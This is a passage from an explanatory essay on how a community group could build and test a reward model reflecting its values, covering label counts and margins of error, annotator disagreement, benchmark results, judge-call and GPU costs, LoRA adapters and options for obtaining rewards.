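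When one reply matched the person's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six scorers favoured style unless told which mattered more. The average gap was 33 percentage points, with the largest, 46.6, for the Skywork model built on Qwen3. Without a profile, the scorers leaned toward secular values, and some preferred cold, formal replies to warm ones, which is a bad starting point for a charter that calls for kindness. The replies were synthetic and in English, so a group would need to repeat the test with its own material.

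### How many labels are enough

A test on a sample of cases gives only an estimate of the reward's accuracy. If the labels are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of labels)

| Labels | Margin at 73% measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.3 points |
| 100 | ±8.7 points |
| 200 | ±6.2 points |
| 800 | ±3.1 points |
| 3,200 | ±1.5 points |

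The prompt classifier for Apertus matched 73% of 800 labels, so its accuracy on similar prompts is probably between 70% and 76%. With 100 labels, the range would have been 64% to 82%, which is too wide to tell a mediocre scorer from a good one. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

Labels on the same case are not independent. If eight members each label the same 100 cases, the group has 800 labels. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same case, those labels provide about as much information as 178 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 6.5 percentage points. Labeling new cases therefore improves an accuracy estimate more than collecting extra labels on existing cases.

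Comparing two rewards takes fewer labels if both score the same cases. Suppose one gets 73% of 800 cases right and the other 77%. If each reward had scored a different set of 800 cases, the margin of error on the four-point difference would be 4.2 points, so the difference could be luck. When both score the same cases, the difference depends only on the cases where exactly one reward is right. If there are 96 of these and the better reward is right on 64, the margin of error falls to 2.4 points and the difference is fairly clear.

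An overall figure can also hide a subgroup that the reward serves badly. If a fifth of the 800 labels come from a linguistic minority, the reward could match 78% of the majority's choices and 53% of the minority's and still score 73% overall. The minority's figure rests on 160 labels and has a margin of error of 7.7 points, so the reward may be no better than chance for them. The group building the reward should collect extra labels from small subgroups and report their results separately, though with 20 subgroups, about one will look unusual by chance.

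In Re3Culture, the average difference in values between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A test based only on answers from young city dwellers might therefore misjudge a community almost as badly as one based on answers from people in another country.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

No single score can match everyone's choices when members disagree. If 60% of members prefer one reply about the father and 40% prefer the other, even a perfect reward can match at most 60% of the individual choices on that case.

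A group can estimate this ceiling by having several members label the same cases, and this is the best reason to pay for repeated labels. Suppose two randomly chosen members agree 66% of the time, as the volunteers who labelled prompts for Apertus did. In a test with two options, the ceiling is then between 66% and 78%. It is 78% if every case splits the members about 78 to 22, and 66% if members are unanimous on some cases and evenly split on the rest. A reward that matches 73% of choices could therefore be close to the best possible, although the same score would be poor on a test with undisputed answers.

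Scoring the reward against the majority's choice removes the ceiling but requires knowing what the majority thinks. A panel of five picks the minority's answer 32% of the time when the community is split 60 to 40, and about 1% of the time when the split is 90 to 10. It makes sense to report accuracy separately for cases with near-consensus, where a miss is a real fault, and to check that the reward gives both answers similar scores where members are divided.

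Reddit votes show how divided a single community can be. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, January 2026) is a benchmark of 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each item has about four replies to a post, and the votes determine the community's favorite. The average spread of the votes, measured as entropy, was 1.54 bits. Four replies with 60%, 20%, 13% and 7% of the votes would have about that much spread. With that split, rewarding only the top reply would ignore roughly 40% of the votes.

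CommunityBench tests 17 finished models rather than reward models. The finished models had to choose a community's favourite reply, predict how its votes would be split, write in its style, and identify the community from its preferences. DeepSeek-V3 was best at choosing the favourite, scoring 40.3% compared with about 25% for guessing. When predicting the vote split, the best model identified the top reply 34.5% of the time. Models did worse on small communities than on popular ones.

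GPT-4o did much better at identifying the right community, with 84% accuracy, but it was mostly recognising topics and wording, since it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the votes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, an LLM judge has to choose among replies on a community's behalf, and a short description of a small community is probably not enough for it to do so.

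### Ranking answers against examples

A group may also want to know how strongly an answer expresses a value, for instance to see whether training is making the model kinder or only more polite. Asking an LLM judge for a number is unreliable. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several language models rated how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. For 48% of the items, the models disagreed about whether the text supported the value at all.

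Their alternative is to have the judge rank a new answer among five reference texts of known strength. They do this three times with different references and convert the ranks to a score with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to longer rankings. In the comparison of the two approaches, ranking cut the rate of opposite verdicts to 29% and raised agreement with human labels on which of two texts was stronger from 77.4% to 84.2%. For the father's question, members could write a few dozen replies and order them from coldest to kindest. Each new answer would then take three longer judge calls instead of one. The score would measure how kind an answer is, but members would still have to say how kind they want answers to be.

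Kim and colleagues used this method mainly to test ten finished models by prompting them to express 32 values more or less strongly. Some, including Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, hardly changed their responses when told to reject benevolence. When the prompt set targets for two opposed values, models tended to favor one over the other. A group that relies on prompting instead of training can expect a similar tradeoff when honesty and kindness conflict.

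### Counting the judge calls

Testing a reward takes few judge calls, but training on it can take a great many. In the instruction-following stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 256 prompts at every step. With an average of 2.7 criteria per prompt and 90 steps, that makes

256 × 16 × 2.7 × 90 = 995,328 criterion checks

There were fewer judge calls because Python functions checked many of the criteria. Code can check few of the criteria in a charter, so a group should plan for close to the full million calls.

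A call with 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs $0.009 at the prices used earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same call to GPT-4o-mini costs at most a twentieth of that. The fixed set in the table has 5,000 prompts with 16 answers each and the same average number of criteria.

| Task | Calls | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score both answers in 800 test cases | 1,600 | $14 | $1 |
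| Score a fixed training set once | 216,000 | $1,900 | $100 |
| One online training run | 995,000 | $9,000 | $450 |
| Ten online training runs | 10 million | $90,000 | $4,500 |

Checking all of an answer's criteria in one call would cut the calls in an online run to about 369,000, but it would make the checks somewhat less transparent.

The last row is the realistic one, because few groups get a training run right the first time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that experiments and failed runs took 91% to 93% of the GPU time spent on reinforcement learning for Olmo 3. A group can reuse stored scores for a fixed set however often it retrains.

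An open-weight judge replaces the fee with GPU time. At the pace Weng and colleagues measured when scoring overlapped with answer generation, 90 steps would take about 11 hours on 32 GPUs, with half of the GPUs running the judge. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run would cost about $720. All the GPU cost estimates here scale with the rental price, which varies.

### The scale of a full recipe

The Olmo 3 study shows how much smaller such a run is than the work of building a model. The post-training figures below cover the final runs and exclude the imitation training that both kinds of model shared.

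| Part of Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, post-training | 4,169 | $8,300 |
| 32B Instruct, post-training | 7,128 | $14,300 |
| 7B Think, post-training | 10,046 | $20,100 |
| 32B Think, post-training | 96,561 | $193,000 |
| All final runs, including the base models | 1.49 million | $3 million |
| Final runs and development | 8.34 million | $16.7 million |

The total leaves out another 4.9 million hours on a different type of GPU, which the team used to generate training data.

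Whether the model answers directly or reasons at length matters more here than the choice of reward. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as post-training its Instruct counterpart, which answers directly. Generating answers during reinforcement learning accounted for 87% of the energy used to post-train the reasoning model, because those answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Advice to the father's family needs only a few hundred tokens, so a community with little money should probably start with an Instruct model.

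### Training an adapter

Groups can save memory by training an adapter instead of the whole model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and adds two thin matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

Fully training an eight-billion-parameter model with a standard optimiser takes about 128 gigabytes of memory for the weights and the optimiser's records. Training an adapter instead takes little more than the 16 gigabytes for the frozen weights, which fits on a single GPU with room for the text. Switching the adapter off also recovers the starting model, so the KL penalty doesn't require a second copy of it.

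There is good evidence that this works with reinforcement learning. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that training adapters worked as well as full training on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. This is probably because each answer's reward carries very little information, so a small adapter can store it. Those rewards came from checking answers, and the results could be different with noisy judgements about values.

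Adapters reduce the cost of updating the model but not the cost of generating answers. They let a group use fewer or smaller GPUs, but they won't make the run much faster. In Olmo 3's runs, the GPUs that updated the model were already idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new answers. Adapters also don't stop the policy from exploiting a bad reward.

### Three ways to get a reward

People's time often costs more than computing. Re3Culture's contractors charged between $15 and $28.50 per participant-hour, including recruitment and quality checks. At those rates, a label costs $0.50 to $0.95 if a member needs two minutes to read two replies and choose one. A test set of 800 cases with five labels each would cost $2,000 to $3,800, unless members volunteer. Every option below needs that test set, as well as GPU time to train the policy.

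| Option | Labels for training | Computing for the reward | What is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt an existing judge with the charter | None | $450 or less to $9,000 per online run | The judge follows style or its own leanings instead of the charter |
| Fine-tune an open reward model on 5,000 comparisons | $2,500 to $4,750 | A few GPU-hours | The model keeps its old leanings, and nobody can read its reasons |
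| Collect 50,000 new comparisons and train on them | $25,000 to $47,500 | Probably under $100 | The choices record helpfulness more than values, or miss part of the community |

Prompting a judge is the obvious place to start, since the group can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon and rerun the test for a few dollars. If the judge fails mainly on near-miss pairs, better instructions may help, such as telling it to put values before style. If it still fails, the group can use the failures to decide which comparisons to collect.

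Fine-tuning is then the better use of money, provided the new comparisons include many pairs in which the response expressing the right value is written in the less attractive style. The Skywork model that a group would most naturally start from had the strongest preference for style in Ghate and colleagues' test, and 5,000 ordinary comparisons might not remove that preference. Nobody has shown how many targeted comparisons would.

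Collecting 50,000 comparisons is hard to justify for a single model. It makes more sense for a language community or a church that expects to retrain every year or two, because it can reuse the comparisons after replacing the model and the judge. Such a group should store each member's choice separately, along with the member's stated reason and subgroup, so that later members can recount the votes under a different rule.
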